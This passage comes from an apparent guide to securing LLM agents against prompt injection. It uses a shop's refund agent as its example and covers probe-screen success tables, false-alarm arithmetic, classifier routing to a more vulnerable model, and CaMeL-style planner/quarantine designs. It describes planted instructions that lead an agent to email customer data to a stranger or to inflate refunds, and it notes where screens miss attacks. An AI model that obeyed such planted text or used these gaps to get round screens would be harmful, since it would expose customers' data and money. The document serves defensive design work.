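The shop's program has to trust the classifier's answer just as it trusted `read_email`. The classifier is another model call that can be wrong, and EchoLeak got past one that Microsoft had built for this purpose. The table shows Anthropic's tests with the stronger version of Shade on models that reasoned before acting. Dividing the attack success rate with probes by the rate without them gives roughly the share of otherwise successful attacks that such a screen misses.

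| Model | Attempts that succeeded without probes | With probes | Share that got past the probes | Scenarios broken at least once with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four in five of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5 but only one in five of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. Perhaps the attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 were less obvious, and a screen would also tend to miss them. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that a screen's catch rate for one model will hold for another.

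The probes cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But when an attacker had 200 attempts, the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. Such probes help much more against an attacker who plants one page than against one who keeps trying.

The best result was for browser agents, which testers attacked ten times in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with auto mode none did. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 1,100 would still be compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.3%. The testers also reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The result is therefore good evidence that auto mode stops known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop attacks designed to get past it.

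Screens also raise false alarms, and Anthropic's injection results do not give their rate. Even a low rate matters because most text is harmless. Suppose the shop's agent reads 100,000 tool results a month, ten of which contain planted instructions. A screen that catches 80% of the planted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces

10 × 0.80 = 8 real alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

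More than 99% of the alarms are false. If each alarm sends an email to the staff, about 1,000 customers wait longer so that the shop can stop eight attacks. If staff get used to dismissing alarms, they will probably dismiss the eight real ones too. To cut the false alarms to 100, the screen could wrongly flag only one harmless text in 1,000.

A classifier can also interfere with another defence. Fable 5.1 runs with separate classifiers that look for requests about hacking or biological weapons. When the hacking classifier flags a request, Anthropic's products send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. These figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded.

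None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This does not prove it would have resisted the others, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests. But a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent requests to a model that was vulnerable to another kind of attack. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with browser agents, where an older model received 16% of the attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

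The shop chose a model for its resistance to planted text, but a classifier it never called could decide which model read the email. This is a form of drift, because the model could change within a single day.

### Separating reading from deciding

The remaining approach assumes that a planted instruction will sometimes fool the model, and limits what the program will do when that happens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The shop agent's simple loop breaks this rule because it can still pay refunds after opening a stranger's web page.

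CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a planner decides what to do but never sees the output of any tool, and a quarantined model reads that output but makes no decisions. The planner writes its plan as a short program. For a refund that depends on a damage report, the plan might be:

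```
1  order = look_up(read(email, "order number"))
2  report = open_page(read(email, "link to damage report"))
3  amount = read(report, "cost of the damage")
4  if may_pay(order, amount): pay(order, amount)
```

The planner writes these lines from the shop's own instructions before any model reads the email. Each `read` sends a piece of text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value. If the damage report contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may well be misled, but it can only return a strange value for `amount`. The plan has no step that sends an email, and the planner never receives the text containing the instruction.

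This stops attacks on the agent's *control flow*, the sequence of steps it takes. Attacks on the *data flow*, which make the agent carry out the right task with false information, are harder to prevent. If the page contains a false claim that the whole set of mugs broke, the quarantined model may return 40 instead of the correct 12, and the plan will continue to line 4 with the wrong amount.

CaMeL deals with part of this problem by controlling how data moves through the plan. The program records where each value came from, and ordinary code checks that record before a tool runs. In the shop, such a check could look like this:

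```
1  function may_pay(order, amount):
2      if amount > order.paid - order.refunded: return false
3      if amount.source == "web page" and amount > 20:
4          return ask_person(order, amount)
5      return true
```

Line 2 repeats the earlier validator. Line 3 is new and treats the same number differently depending on who supplied it. A $40 refund based on the shop's own price list would go through, while one based on a stranger's page would need a person's approval. The program records the source without asking a model, so nothing written on the page can change it. A $12 claim would still pass if the customer had invented the damage, but that is ordinary fraud and equally possible with human staff.

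*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this design with the alternatives. The design needs no access to the model's internals, so a company can add it around a rented model. Unlike a phrase filter, a rule about the origin of data does not depend on how an attacker words a request. An isolated environment is too coarse on its own, because if it allows email at all, an agent that has read planted text can send private data in a plausible message. A check on each tool call can block that message based on where its contents came from.

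CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that this makes them hard to check before they run. Python determines the types of values only while a program is running, lets errors change which step comes next, and allows code to inspect itself. For example, if a strange value in a web page can cause an error, and the plan reacts to errors, the page's author has some influence over the plan's steps. The paper proposes a stricter language in which software could prove, before a plan runs, that private data cannot reach an outsider.

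Somebody also has to write a rule for every tool, and a rule with a mistake fails like any other code, as GitHub's lockdown mode did. More recently, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* applied the same division of labour to a monitor that watches agents, with one role reading untrusted text and the other giving the verdict. The paper left this design out of its main comparison.

### What the restrictions take away

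The larger cost is in the work an agent can no longer do. If a customer's email ends with "and please cancel my other order", the plan has no step for it, because the planner wrote the plan without reading the email. To add the step, the planner would have to see the stranger's text, which is exactly what the design prevents. The shop can choose among several arrangements, each of which gives something up:

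| Arrangement | What a planted instruction can still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The model only picks one of several standard replies | Cause the wrong standard reply | Answers that nobody wrote in advance |
| The program fixes the tool calls before it opens the email | Change the values in those calls | Follow-up steps that depend on the email |
| A model without tools extracts an order number and an amount, and ordinary code does the rest | Produce a wrong number or amount | Requests that don't fit the two fields |
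| A person approves each payment | Mislead the person | Staff time |

The third arrangement is the shop's original refund function plus the validator. Turning the function into an agent that opens links and chooses its own tools made it more useful but easier to attack.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes designs that deliberately limit an agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

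A limit in code that removes a tool reduces an attacker's success rate for that action to zero, however many times they try. The rate stays at zero even if the provider updates the model or silently sends a request to a different one. If a defence instead leaves a success rate of 0.1%, an attack is likely to succeed given enough attempts, and the rate can change when the model does.

People who prefer to rely on better models can point to falling attack success rates. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and on the newer version of the test it fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Many people want an agent because they can't list its steps in advance, and an assistant that can't read hotel pages is of little use for planning a trip. If resistance keeps improving at this pace, the work lost to a strict design chosen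 today might soon outweigh the losses it prevents.

That trend comes from attacks that people wrote in earlier competitions. Opus 5 looked strong against those attacks, but the stronger Shade succeeded against it in nine out of ten attempts. So the argument depends partly on which attackers a company expects, which it can't learn from the published tests.

Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends even more on how much damage one successful attack would do. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a month, and an unrestricted agent handles 900 of them while a restricted one handles 700. The restrictions then leave staff with 200 more emails, which is about 17 hours of work a month at five minutes each. If 20 of the 1,000 emails contain planted instructions, and 1% of these succeed against the unrestricted agent, the shop can expect one successful attack every five months.

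If the validator limits each successful attack to a $40 refund, the expected loss is $8 a month, far less than 17 hours of wages. If attackers adapt and their success rate rises to 20%, the loss is $160 a month, though easier refunds would probably attract more attackers. If the agent can instead read every customer's record and send email, one successful attack could expose all of those customers. If that loss is $100,000, the expected loss at the original 1% success rate is $20,000 a month.
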